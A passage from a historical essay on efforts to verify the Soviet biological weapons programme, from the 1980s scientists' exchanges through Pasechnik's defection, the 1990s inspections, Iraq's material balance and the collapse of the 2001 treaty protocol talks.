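| A visit to a site the hosts chose goes well | 0.90 | 0.95 | 49% |
| A visit to a site she chose goes well | 0.30 | 0.90 | 25% |
| A visit to a site she chose is refused or goes badly | 0.70 | 0.10 | 88% |

More assurances would help only if they were independent, and she would need about 27 of them to lower her estimate of the chance of cheating to 25 per cent. A delegation whose members had all attended the same briefing could not supply them, however large it was.

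The last row of the table explains much of the difference. With these numbers, a visit to a site of her choice has a 40 per cent chance of going badly, and if it does, she has a strong reason to suspect cheating. There is only a 3 per cent chance that the scientist will fail to reassure her, so asking is a poor test for cheating.

A skilled listener would notice a silent official or a partial answer, but such signs are evidence of a weapons programme only if innocent hosts show them less often. The Americans had also met their guests with heavy security and could not say what hundreds of private firms were making. The Soviet visitors could have wrongly found that just as suspicious.

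The Leningrad visit belongs in the second row. The academies' groups never reached the third row, although Shelokov's list was a serious attempt to prepare for it.

### What the meetings achieved

The meetings failed to detect cheating, but that was not their stated purpose. Lederberg wrote in 1986 that the question of what the military site in Sverdlovsk was doing would have to be settled at other levels. He wanted the group to build confidence and think about how verification could work.

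The discussions produced useful thinking. In 1986 the two sides mostly exchanged principles, but by 1989 they were arguing about particular quantities, floor plans and committee membership, and scientists had shown where each idea was weak. The exchange of visits also set a precedent, because even a visit that proved little made it harder to say that such visits were impossible. The Soviet group had asked to see how the Americans worked, the Americans had shown them part of a military laboratory, and 17 months later the Soviet General Staff let foreigners into one of its own laboratories.

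The meetings also gave a group of Soviet civilian scientists a reason to study a subject that had belonged to the military. A summary of the 1988 meeting said they were gradually learning about biological arms control, and expressed the hope that they were also learning about their own country's programme from what Moscow had sent to the United Nations. By 1989 they were questioning Rayevsky in front of foreigners, and Ivanov said that the government had asked for their advice. We don't know whether that advice changed anything. The Politburo began to discuss its weapons stocks a month after the first Moscow meeting, but nothing in the minutes connects the two.

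Some benefits of the meetings had little to do with weapons. Prozorovsky admitted in London that Soviet data on epidemics had been secret for years, but said figures on plague, cholera and other diseases were now being published. American health departments offered to train Soviet specialists. Gorbachev's policy of openness was the main reason the data was published, but the Americans gave people like Prozorovsky a practical model.

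The harm the talks did is harder to measure. They gave Soviet officials a friendly audience for false claims. At the London meeting, Ivanov read out a proposal that countries stop making accusations based on false arguments. He thought this referred to yellow rain, an accusation that deserved to be dropped, but the same principle would have protected the real programme. Some of the Americans also came to assume from the outset that the Soviet Union was complying, as Steinbruner did in his paper. But the American government never adopted that assumption, and the group could not make it do so.

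The October meeting ended with several items undiscussed. Both sides agreed to exchange working papers before they met again. Rusten thought the Soviet scientists were working to a short deadline, presumably so they could advise their government before the treaty's next review conference.

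## How the secret came out, 1989 to 1992

In late October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik went to the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. About three weeks earlier, Lederberg's group had visited the army's medical institute in Leningrad. Pasechnik directed another institute in the same city, the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations, which was one of Biopreparat's main research centres. British officials flew him to England and kept his defection quiet. His name did not appear in the British press until The Spectator (1993) printed it more than three years later.

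### What Pasechnik changed

Christopher Davis of Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff helped question him. In the PBS Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, he recalled that British analysts had felt sure of a large secret programme by the mid-to-late 1980s, but many academics did not believe them. He said the analysts had "quite a lot of the bones" but very little information about actual weapons.

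Davis said his heart sank when he read the first message about the defector, because it implied that part of the programme was strategic. He meant that the Soviet military wanted weapons that could decide a war by spreading diseases such as plague and smallpox among civilians. Over the next few months Pasechnik described a network that had operated across the Soviet Union since the early 1970s. *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, his obituary in The Irish Times, puts the number of scientists and technicians in the network at several thousand. Smithson's later estimate is far higher, but it covers all kinds of staff, and Pasechnik had directed only one institute.

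The general accusation had already been published, but neither satellites nor the Soviet declarations had revealed what Biopreparat was for. Pasechnik could tell the British which civilian institutes worked on weapons and what they were trying to make, giving the British and American governments a list of places to ask about.

One of his remarks also reminded American officials of their own embarrassing false messages of 1969 to 1971 about a secret American programme, according to Leitenberg's slides for a talk, published by CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. The CIA then studied what the Soviet side had believed after Nixon's renunciation.

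Pasechnik might have exaggerated to please his hosts, and the British spent months on his account before they acted. Soviet papers that became public much later show that officials in Moscow feared he would tell the truth.

### The argument in Moscow

Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the party's Central Committee, kept many of these papers. Hoffman (2010) published translations of eight of them in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. They are unusually good evidence because officials wrote them for each other, with no foreign reader in mind.

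The first dispute was over the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In December 1989 senior officials decided to go on blaming natural causes, although the internal note recording their decision includes a hint that the military compound might have been involved. On 5 January 1990 the foreign ministry tried to be slightly more open. It sent 15 people a draft resolution to tell the West that the accident was under investigation and to exchange some information with the Americans.

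Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected five days later. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound, and that an exchange would contradict all the Soviet Union's statements that it had never had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the passage and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Katayev and a colleague commented that Karpov had no right to disclose such information to the people on the list.

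Yazov's second argument would have applied to any admission, however small. Each denial since 1975 had made the next one harder to avoid, and a ministry that admitted even part of the truth would have had to explain all the earlier statements.

### Protests in private

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Sir Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest to the foreign ministry. Leitenberg dated this to mid-March in his testimony to Congress, but his slides and the Soviet papers date it to May. The ambassadors said they had information about a large secret programme, and that their governments wanted to settle the matter without public discussion.

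They had reasons for discretion. Neither government wanted to weaken Gorbachev, who was giving up tanks and missiles on a scale nobody had expected. The National Security Archive's *Washington Camp David summit 30 years ago* (2020) quotes Matlock's view that Gorbachev that month was "less a man in control than an embattled leader". Lithuania had declared independence in March, and the future of Germany was still open.

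Three days after the protest, Shevardnadze took the American secretary of state, James Baker, to see a monastery at Zagorsk, a town that also housed the military's virology institute. With only two interpreters in the car, Baker handed him a short paper on what the United States knew. Baker remembered Shevardnadze saying that "he didn't think it could be so", but that he would check. Shevardnadze's own ministry had lost the argument with Yazov four months earlier.

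President George Bush raised the subject with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June. Leitenberg's slides, which rely here on Soviet documents and Gorbachev's book, describe a weak performance by Bush. He did not feel able to go through the CIA's ten-page summary himself and kept saying that he was not sure. Gorbachev first promised to find out, then said that his country had no such weapons but that he had heard the Americans did. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, met Gorbachev in Moscow the same month. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union* (2016), a catalogue entry for the British record of their talk, lists biological weapons among about fifteen subjects. The foundation notes that Britain's policy file on these weapons for 1989 to 1991 is still closed, so the British account rests largely on what people like Davis have chosen to tell.

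By Leitenberg's count, senior British and American officials pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success.

Few of the Soviet officials who handled the denials believed them. Biopreparat and the commission that oversaw the arms industry wrote the reply to the May protest, and Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy director, took it to the foreign ministry. Karpov told him that he knew who Alibek was and what he did, and that "none of what is written here is true". Alibek agreed, and later called the reply a lie from beginning to end.

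### What Gorbachev knew

The day after the ambassadors' protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a three-page letter about the programme. Gorbachev had asked for it. Zaikov wrote that by 1985 the military had twelve biological agents ready for use and the means to deliver them. So when Gorbachev told Bush at Camp David that the Soviet Union had no such weapons, he had known otherwise for at least two and a half weeks.

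How much Gorbachev knew before that is less certain. Hoffman considers his earlier role unclear. Leitenberg writes that Politburo documents, which date back to November 1986, show with "absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of the illegal programme. Smithson says he approved the five-year plan a few months later, which also suggests he knew, though that account relies on Alibek. He very probably knew the outline of the programme from 1986.

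Gorbachev may not have known much more than the outline. Zaikov's letter gave a selective history, included some disinformation and claimed that the United States was doing the same work, which may be where Gorbachev got his retort to Bush. Outside the arms commission, supposedly only Gorbachev, Zaikov, Yazov and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, knew everything, and the other three had an interest in what Gorbachev believed.

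Gorbachev agreed to destroy 40,000 tanks but did not close a programme that could ruin his reputation. Leitenberg's explanation is that he was politically weak. During 1990, while food was running short and the republics were breaking away, Gorbachev turned for support to the KGB and the military, the two institutions he would have had to confront to close the programme. Leitenberg offers this as the best available answer but says it is unproven, and it does not explain why Gorbachev did not act before 1990, when he was stronger.

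### The reply of August 1990

Baker gave Shevardnadze a second paper in July. Officials met in Zaikov's office on 27 and 30 July to write the answer, which Shevardnadze gave Baker at their next meeting, in Siberia on 1 August. *Biological weapons*, the talking points he used, states "We have no biological weapons" and says that "at the present time" nobody in the country was violating the treaty. In fact, although the military had begun to destroy its stocks, advanced research continued and so, by Leitenberg's account, did production.

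The final text differs a little from the draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990). The officials added that the leadership had taken "special decisions" and had instructed the authorities to comply rigorously. A careful listener might have doubted that the Soviet Union had always kept the treaty, since it would then have had little need for such decisions.

In the same document, Shevardnadze made the one real concession, offering visits to any biological site named in the American paper and inviting American scientists to work at these sites that year. The paper drew on Pasechnik's debriefing, so in effect a defector had chosen the sites. Shevardnadze never explained the episode. In his memoirs he mentioned an "unpleasant story" that might have made Baker doubt his honesty, and remarked that lying is always unproductive.

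### Four sites in two weeks

After long negotiations, a small team of British and American experts flew to the Soviet Union in January 1991. They had two weeks to visit four of Biopreparat's five main centres, in Leningrad, at Lyubuchany and Obolensk south of Moscow, and at Koltsovo near Novosibirsk. The itinerary did not include the fifth, the production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, or any military institute.

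The Soviets had been preparing for visitors for years. According to the CISSM slides, the Politburo took up biological weapons in November 1986 because negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty seemed likely to bring foreign inspectors into Soviet factories. It set a timetable of about 18 months for removing the stocks and the machines that filled bombs. The military and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, but removed both between 1989 and 1991. The prospect of inspection had prompted the Politburo to act three years before Pasechnik left, but it also gave the programme time to get rid of the evidence that would have been hardest to explain away.

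Davis found everything "squeaky clean". The hosts filled the schedule with speeches, forbade video and insisted on taking photographs themselves. If the visitors doubted that a piece of equipment served medicine or industry, the hosts said it was for defence. Davis thought some of the hosts had never met a Westerner and did not know the treaty existed. He may have been right about the treaty. Biopreparat scientists have since said nobody told them about it, and *Pravda*'s 1975 report that the treaty had come into force left out the articles containing the ban.

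The tensest moment came at Obolensk, in a large steel test chamber. The light did not work, and the hosts blamed the bulb or the switch. When a colleague passed Davis a small torch, a Soviet official seized his hand and held on for some minutes, apparently mistaking the torch for a secret sampling device. The team then saw by torchlight that the inside of the heavy door was badly dented. Davis asked how that could have happened if nobody had set off explosions in there. The hosts replied that workmen had hammered the door because it did not fit well.

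At Vector, the virus institute at Koltsovo, Davis's group asked to see two particular buildings and asked whether the institute had any smallpox. By international agreement, the Soviet Union could keep the virus only in Moscow. The staff said no, then kept the visitors in a room for about an hour while they telephoned around the site for instructions. The visitors also saw a system for tracking how airborne particles move over hills and towns. Their hosts described it as pollution research, which it could have been.

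Some of these observations are stronger evidence than others. Davis mentions that guns hung on the wall of one institute's guardroom and that Obolensk felt ominous, but he had arrived expecting a weapons centre, and an innocent Soviet laboratory that handled plague might have had armed guards too. The hour of telephoning could have been due to panic among junior staff who had no authority to answer. The dented door is stronger evidence because the hosts' explanation, that a hammer had caused the dents, was poor, and the visitors could judge it for themselves.

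Pasechnik's account helped the team decide how to use its two weeks. They could insist on seeing the rooms that mattered and skip some of the speeches. They knew to ask about smallpox, which visitors to a laboratory that openly studied other dangerous viruses would hardly have thought to do. They could also notice when an answer contradicted something they already knew, which Lederberg's group had been unable to do in Leningrad in 1989. But visitors briefed by a defector may find what he told them to expect, so the team might have come home suspicious even if Pasechnik had been wrong about Vector.

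According to Hoffman, they came home more suspicious than before, but without an admission. Davis says his team repeatedly asked to meet Yuri Kalinin, Biopreparat's director, but that he was always too busy.

### The Soviet visit to America

The British had opposed any return visit, arguing that only one side was under suspicion. The Americans agreed to one, and in December 1991 a Soviet group from Biopreparat, the defence ministry and the diplomatic service, presumably including some KGB officers, toured former American weapons sites. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, once the main production plant, they saw rusting machinery and buildings that other organisations had taken over. Davis, who took part in the policy, says that the Americans described their old programme in more detail than even their British allies had heard. The Americans promised not to attack Moscow publicly and hoped for the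 same frankness in return.

The visit persuaded some of the group. Others argued at home that the United States could restart its programme within months. Davis calls this nonsense, but a tour of empty buildings cannot refute such a claim, and Western governments had correctly made a similar one about Soviet standby plants. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia followed the visit with an account of the Soviet programme.

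Alibek, a member of the delegation, was one of those persuaded. He has said the trip convinced him that there was no American programme, which removed the justification he had heard throughout his career.

### How far to believe Alibek

Alibek resigned in 1992 and left for the United States with his family that autumn. He was a colonel who never wore his uniform and carried two internal passports, one of which identified him as a civilian employee. He had been first deputy chief of Biopreparat since 1988 and had attended meetings at the Kremlin, the army's headquarters and many of the institutes. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he says he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the programme. That is plausible, since he had helped to run all the institutes, while Pasechnik had run only one.

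Alibek's memoir is less reliable than his rank suggests. It opens with a meeting in 1988 at which a general tells him that the leadership has decided to arm SS-18 missiles with disease agents, a use that Alibek says nobody had considered before. According to Leitenberg's slides, however, work on an SS-18 warhead had begun in the 1970s and stalled, Alibek had not mentioned the weapon in his debriefings, and American intelligence did not believe that it existed. The meeting may well have happened, because generals plan for weapons that never get built. But readers could easily conclude that a working biological missile had threatened American cities.

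The omission from the debriefings gives some reason to doubt his later account. His questioners in 1992 wanted this kind of information, and he was speaking in private, soon after the events. By 1999 he was writing for the public, and his stated aim was to show that defences against such weapons were dangerously inadequate, so he had a reason to present the threat at its greatest.

The evidence is more favourable to him on production, where the CIA and the Pentagon doubted his figures. Smithson reports that Westerners who later visited Stepnogorsk were astonished by how much the plant could have made. It may have made less than that, so both sides may have been partly right.

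Neither defector was cleared to know about decisions at the top, and Zilinskas points out that the officers and officials who ran the programme have spoken about it only to deny it. Nearly everything outsiders know therefore comes from the civilian half, so they know Biopreparat in detail but have only a sketchy picture of the General Staff, regardless of which mattered more. The defectors' accounts of what they saw at their own institutes deserve more trust than what they had heard about others, especially where a document or a later visit agrees with them.

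### Yeltsin's admission

At the end of 1991 the Americans gave the CIA's memorandum to Andrei Kozyrev, the foreign minister of the new Russian government. Yeltsin also had a good report from one of his own deputies. In January 1992 he stopped in Britain on his way to the United States and spoke to Douglas Hurd, the foreign secretary. According to Davis, Yeltsin raised the subject himself, saying that he had discovered the programme was still going on, wanted to dismiss its chiefs and would move the scientists to peaceful work. He also mentioned research into the influence of various substances on human genes. Davis found this chilling, but one of Yeltsin's generals later called it a mix-up. Yeltsin was not a biologist, and his admission established that there had been a programme but not much about what it involved.

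Leitenberg gives Yeltsin less credit, saying that the United States forced him to make the admission public. The two accounts are compatible if he spoke freely in private but needed pressure to repeat the admission publicly. On 11 April he decreed the end of the programme. *Izvestiya* reported in a headline on 27 April that the ban meant work had been under way "And We Were Deceived" (listed in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*). CISSM (2019) describes the admission as the only case in which a superpower has acknowledged totally violating an arms control treaty made since the Second World War.

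The men who had run the programme kept their jobs. Kalinin and General Yevstigneyev had advised Yeltsin to continue it. Yeltsin promised the Americans and the British that he would dismiss both, along with two other generals, but he never did. He had put one of those other two, Anatoly Kuntsevich, in charge of the commission that was supposed to oversee the treaty.

### Whether less would have been enough

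Diplomatic pressure had failed for a decade before Pasechnik arrived. The Carter and Reagan administrations made six or seven formal protests over Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet foreign ministry accused them of harming the treaty or destroying détente. In 1990, getting an offer of visits took less than three months, partly because Gorbachev needed Western goodwill and partly because the Americans could now name the buildings.

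On its own, Pasechnik's testimony would have convinced two governments and perhaps nobody else. Britain and the United States kept his evidence secret, and other members of the treaty went on receiving false Soviet declarations. When the members met to review the treaty in September 1991, the Soviet Union was among the states that supplied a document on compliance. London and Washington had known for almost two years that it was breaking the treaty. Publishing the evidence would have put more pressure on Moscow, but it might also have strengthened the hardliners who tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991. There is no way to tell whether it would have ended the programme sooner.

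Visitors would probably have found little without an insider. According to the CISSM slides, only 30 of the 4,200 people who worked at Vector had clearance for offensive work. A visitor who picked one employee at random would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of talking to someone with that clearance, although many of the others had guessed that offensive work was going on.

The collapse of the Soviet economy did as much as any protest to stop the work. Smithson reports that funding cuts in 1991 essentially halted the programme before it could produce its newest agents. Davis later heard that staff at some institutes he had visited had gone six months without pay.

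Political change came closest to exposing the programme by itself. From 1990 journalists and pathologists in Russia were uncovering the truth about Sverdlovsk without a defector's help, and after 1991 former weapons scientists began to publish memoirs. Much of the story would probably have emerged in time. But in January 1992 the generals were advising a new and distracted president to continue the programme, and much of his evidence against them had come from Pasechnik through the CIA. Even then, his decree did not open any military institutes. After further defections, the British and Americans pressed Russia to promise access to those sites in a joint statement that September.

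## Inspections, joint research and treaty talks since 1992

In the joint statement of September 1992, Russia opened its civilian laboratories to Britain and the United States, but not its military ones. American and British experts could visit any non-military biological site at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings, as long as they respected commercial secrets. The three governments left similar rights at military sites for a working group to address, according to the text in the U.S. State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). No visits to military sites followed.

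Russia also said it had already ended offensive research, closed its test site, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30 per cent. The remaining half of the staff, who still had most of the research funding, may well have been doing lawful defensive work, but nobody outside Russia could check.

### What the visitors found

The British government microbiologist David Kelly took part in all the visits that followed, in all three countries, and wrote about them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002). The first, in November 1992, was to Pasechnik's old institute in St Petersburg. Britain and the United States had protested in August because of new information from a defector, and Yeltsin had ordered an inquiry by senior Russian academics. But during the visit, the American and British observers asked the questions while the academics listened.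 The inquiry concluded that the institute was doing nothing wrong. The observers found the inquiry superficial and were unhappy about the work still going on at the institute.

| Date | Visitors | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| November 1992 | American and British | Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations, St Petersburg |
| Autumn 1993 | American and British | Veterinary virology institute, Pokrov; chemical plant, Berdsk |
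| January 1994 | American and British | Chemical plant, Omutninsk; microbiology institute, Obolensk |
| February 1994 | Russian | Two Pfizer sites, in Indiana and Connecticut; Plum Island animal disease centre, New York |
| March 1994 | Russian | Evans Medical, Liverpool |

A British minister gave Parliament the same total of five Russian sites in April 1994, according to Hansard (1994), but he dated the autumn visits to September, while Kelly dated them to October.

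At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk the visitors found signs of work done since 1975, when the treaty came into force. They saw large production lines in reinforced buildings, chambers for testing aerosols, much tighter containment than the current work needed, and space for machines to fill weapons. Kelly admitted that none of this was conclusive proof. But a maker of animal vaccines has little reason to build a production hall that can withstand an attack, so the buildings were good evidence that their planners had intended them for weapons production.

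The visitors had far more say over where they went than Lederberg's group did, but the rules still let their hosts hide a good deal. The visitors could see only four sites in each round. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors also wanted to see, but the Russians counted each organisation as a separate site, so seeing one meant giving up a visit somewhere else.

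### Why the visits stopped

When Gorbachev invited the first inspectors in 1990, he asked for nothing in return. By the end of that year, Soviet officials expected to make visits of their own. Kelly thought their reasons were partly domestic, since the directors of secret institutes would find it easier to admit foreigners if the foreigners had to open their own sites too. But reciprocity also allowed Russia to respond to accusations with its own, and it brought Russian inspectors to an American drug company.

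Pfizer's site at Vigo, Indiana, had been a wartime plant for growing anthrax and filling weapons, and its ruined equipment plainly dated from the 1940s. The company's other site, in Groton, Connecticut, was in use. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene personally before it would let the Russians in. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have done commercial harm, but they alarmed the industry, and he could still see the effects eight years later.

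The visit to Liverpool went much better. The Russians suspected Evans Medical of making anthrax, but in fact it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops during the Gulf War. With advisers from two ministries, the company dealt with the inspectors comfortably. Its experience suggests that the problem was manageable, though one well-prepared company does not prove that every company could do the same.

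In April 1994 the three governments met in London to discuss rules for further visits. The rules limited each visit to two days, defined sites narrowly and required both sides to agree on the visit's purpose beforehand. The British and Americans gave a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes. Russia gave its account only in October, and it fell far short of what the other two governments had expected. The diplomats could not agree on access to military institutes or to sites in other countries, such as the former Soviet republics.

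The exchange ended with a letter in April 1996 from Yevgeny Primakov, the Russian foreign minister, to the American secretary of state, which the Americans never answered. They had other business with Russia that was more likely to succeed. Kelly blamed all sides for lacking resolve. He thought the visits had confirmed what Pasechnik said about the sites they covered. But he also described Biopreparat, whose sites the inspectors had spent two years visiting, as the periphery of the programme.

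### The academies' group and the director of Vector

The academies' group met in May 1993 for the first time in more than two years. *Beginning to Plan Our Next Steps* (Husbands 1993), a memo for the American members, records that the Russian delegation now included Lev Sandakhchiev, the director of Vector. Rem Petrov, who led the Russian side, said that institutes of the Soviet Academy had done research on high-priority military problems, although others had applied it. No Soviet delegate had admitted this at the 1980s meetings.

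Sandakhchiev was less frank. A year after Yeltsin's admission, he said that nobody had developed weapons at Vector or Obolensk, two of the programme's main centres. He argued that defectors had already told the Americans everything essential, and at dinner he named three of them. He therefore saw Washington's calls for openness as demands for repentance. He also said that the Russian government had closed all data on biological weapons a few months earlier, so only the president could open the files. Petrov said that the military had the answers about Sverdlovsk and the secret programme.

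Lederberg had been talking to Soviet scientists about biological weapons for eight years. He told the meeting that anyone who studied the problems of verification closely was tempted to conclude it was hopeless. He still wanted to set standards, but expected much of the real evidence to come from national technical means.

Thomas Monath, the former US Army virologist, made the most useful suggestion, which was to pay Russian specialists to develop vaccines and tests for rare diseases such as Lassa fever that no drug company would find profitable. Both sides made this their priority. Husbands also records that they agreed to support delaying the destruction of the last known stocks of smallpox virus, which the two countries had planned to complete by the end of 1993. Sandakhchiev had argued strongly for keeping the stocks. His scientific reasons were respectable and most of the Americans shared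 them, but he ran an institute that had worked on smallpox as a weapon.

### Paying for access

By then many of the old weapons institutes could hardly pay their staff. Sandakhchiev put the average salary of his technical staff at about $15 a month. *Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article in Issues in Science and Technology by the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker, describes how Western governments responded. An international centre opened in Moscow in 1992 with American, European, Japanese and other funding, and paid former weapons scientists roughly $400 to $700 a month for peaceful research. It began with nuclear and missile experts, but by 1998 biologists made up 1,055 of its 17,800 grant holders. In 1996 the US National Academy of Sciences started a similar Pentagon-funded scheme for joint research on dangerous diseases.

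The main purpose was to stop these scientists from working for someone else. Russian scientists told the *New York Times* that at least five colleagues had gone to Iran. Igor Domaradskij, who had held a senior post at Obolensk, wrote that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 but got no reply.

Tucker reports that the grants also gave American scientists unprecedented access to laboratories that had been top secret. A scientist who works with the same colleagues for a year or two can learn what an inspector cannot in two days, such as which equipment people really use and whether their stories change. Long after the official visits had ended, researchers such as Smithson interviewed the programme's former staff and collected much of what is now known about life inside it.

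But an institute that depends on foreign grants has good reason to please its sponsors. Kelly thought such projects gave some confidence about the institutes' future direction, but rarely any insight into their past or convincing proof that Russia was complying. Many of the directors who had run the secret work were still in charge. Some members of Congress objected that the United States might be paying to keep Soviet weapons teams together.

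The money did not bring access to the defence ministry's own institutes, of which Tucker counts five. In December 1998 American and Russian officers agreed in principle to exchange visits to military biodefence sites. Four years later Kelly still described the military side of the programme as concealed.

### Iraq and the missing growth medium

UN inspectors had much stronger rights in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its long-range missiles, and created a body called UNSCOM to check most of this. Kelly and other key members of the teams that had visited Russia joined it. UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to enter any site, take documents and samples, and install cameras. Iraq could not sell its oil freely until the Council was satisfied.

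Iraq admitted to some military research on microbes but denied making weapons. The inspectors broke this story with a method that arms controllers call a material balance. They add up everything a country has imported or made of some material, then subtract what it has used, destroyed or still holds:

unaccounted for = (imported + produced) − (used + destroyed + still in stock)

The material was growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it in 1988 alone, enough to last Iraqi hospitals nearly two centuries at their usual rate of less than 200 kilograms a year. When the inspectors asked where it had gone, Iraqi officials said they had sent much of it to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that about 17 tonnes were still missing and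 that Iraq had probably used them to make weapons agents.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk at Al Hakam, a plant it had described as an animal feed factory. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then also admitted filling bombs and missile warheads, and handed over a large store of documents. Trade records and persistent questioning had produced the first big admission before Kamel left, so Kelly oversimplified Iraq's case when he wrote that both Russia and Iraq denied everything until an important defector came forward.

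The interviews worked because the inspectors had the paperwork. Iraqi scientists could insist that their intentions were peaceful, which nobody could check directly, but they could not explain 17 tonnes of missing powder. Tucker reports that in 1997 UNSCOM also found a document in an Iraqi ministry about a deal with an official Russian delegation for a 5,000-litre fermenter, supposedly for animal feed. Nobody knows whether Russia delivered it.

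A serious weakness of a material balance is that missing material may no longer exist. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 with many questions open, and the American and British governments later treated these gaps as signs of hidden stocks. After the two countries invaded in 2003, American investigators concluded that Iraq had apparently destroyed its biological weapons in the early 1990s and kept too few records to prove it. In 2002 Kelly had called it "remotely possible" that Russia and Iraq had both truly ended their programmes, and Iraq turned out to have done so.

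Other countries are unlikely to accept inspections like these. Iraq had lost a war, was under sanctions and had no veto in the Security Council. Russia has a veto, and Kelly saw little prospect of anything even remotely similar there. The method would also work less well in a large industrial country. Iraq bought its growth medium abroad and had few innocent uses for it, whereas the Soviet Union had a large drug industry, where 17 tonnes would have been much easier to hide.

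### The protocol that failed in 2001

From 1995 the BWC's members tried to write a protocol that would add inspections to the treaty. In September 1998 Bill Clinton and Yeltsin urged the protocol's "successful conclusion" in their *Joint Statement on a Protocol to the Convention* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1998). The draft of 2001 would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants. A new international body would have visited some of these sites, and members could have asked it to investigate any place they suspected. In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft.

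American officials argued that the protocol would give false reassurance, because a cheating state could declare only its clean sites, pass the visits and cite the results as evidence of compliance. The 1989 visit to Leningrad, where the hosts chose the site, supports this argument. John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, said in January 2002 that such arrangements would "actually increase the spectre of biological warfare". Kelly, who did not oppose inspections, also doubted that any procedure devised so far could establish whether Russia had given up its weapons permanently.

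Their other objection was that inspections could expose secrets. Drug companies feared losing valuable knowledge to inspectors, and Kelly names the reaction to the Pfizer visits as one cause of the American rejection. The government also had secrets. In September 2001 the *New York Times* described American biodefence projects that came close to the treaty's limits. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that diplomats said privately that Washington had left these projects out of its annual declarations. If so, the United States would have faced awkward questions from inspectors.

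Supporters wanted the protocol to make cheating riskier and more expensive, and to provide a right of access when suspicion arose. They did not need it to catch every cheat. The Soviet case also supports their argument, because in 1986 the mere prospect of foreign inspectors in chemical plants led the Politburo to order the removal of its biological stocks. Rissanen adds that without a procedure for investigating, states can only trade accusations, so American complaints about cheating strengthened the case for verification.

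The argument about false reassurance seems weaker than the one about secrets. Soviet declarations never reassured the CIA, and a clean inspection report probably would not have either. The governments most likely to be misled were those with little or no intelligence service, and they were already relying on unchecked declarations.

In place of the protocol, Washington proposed letting the UN Secretary-General send a team to investigate a suspicious outbreak. The host would have had to admit the team but would have kept control of the area. Both sides would have had to agree to any steps to clarify other suspicions. The European Union wanted investigators to be able to enter suspected laboratories as well. Had the American plan been in force in April 1979, a team might have reached Sverdlovsk's hospitals and examined the dead, which would have been very useful, but it would have had no clear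 right to enter Compound 19.

On 7 December 2001, less than two hours before the end of a review conference, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. Diplomats from every region were dismayed, and the conference broke off for eleven months. When it resumed, members settled for annual meetings to discuss the treaty but not negotiate. They did not put verification back on their agenda until 2022.

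### Russia's denials and accusations

Russia never gave the full account that Yeltsin's admission had seemed to promise. Instead, in September 2022, after invading Ukraine, it called a formal meeting under Article V to complain about laboratories there that had received American money. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) describes the meeting as inconclusive because the members could not agree on whether the allegations had merit. In October Russia took the complaint to the Security Council under Article VI, but only China voted with it for an investigation.

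China had backed Russia's complaints before the war. In an October 2021 joint statement, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two countries' foreign ministers blamed the United States for ending the protocol talks. They also complained about more than 200 American biological laboratories abroad.

In June 2026 a Russian general said that newly declassified American documents supported the charges, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). He cited a map of Ukrainian laboratories where scientists had studied plague, anthrax, Ebola and other diseases, and said that the previous American administration had concealed information about these sites. Concealment, if true, would be embarrassing, but it is not evidence of weapons, because the treaty allows such research for peaceful purposes. Much of the American money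 came from the Pentagon programme that had helped to secure former Soviet weapons sites, so Russia was citing work meant to reduce the danger from those sites as evidence of a new weapons threat.

The State Department, for its part, said outright in its annual compliance reports from 2021 to 2024 that Russia had an offensive biological weapons programme. In the April 2025 report, as summarised by The Washington Times (2025), it warned that research in Russia, North Korea and Iran raised concerns about their compliance. It also reported that China's military was continuing research with possible military uses, partly with the help of AI. As in 1984, the public versions of these reports contain little evidence, so readers who do not already trust the State Department cannot check its claims.

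In October 2026 the United States pressed Russia for details about the death of a worker from a plague research centre in Siberia. Russia had provided little information, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). Knox (2026) reported in *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* that the State Department then made a formal request. The warning described by the *Journal* concerned Russia's international health obligations, not weapons. Suspicion is natural because the Soviet programme used the health ministry's anti-plague institutes, but these institutes also do civilian work.

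### Where the treaty talks stand

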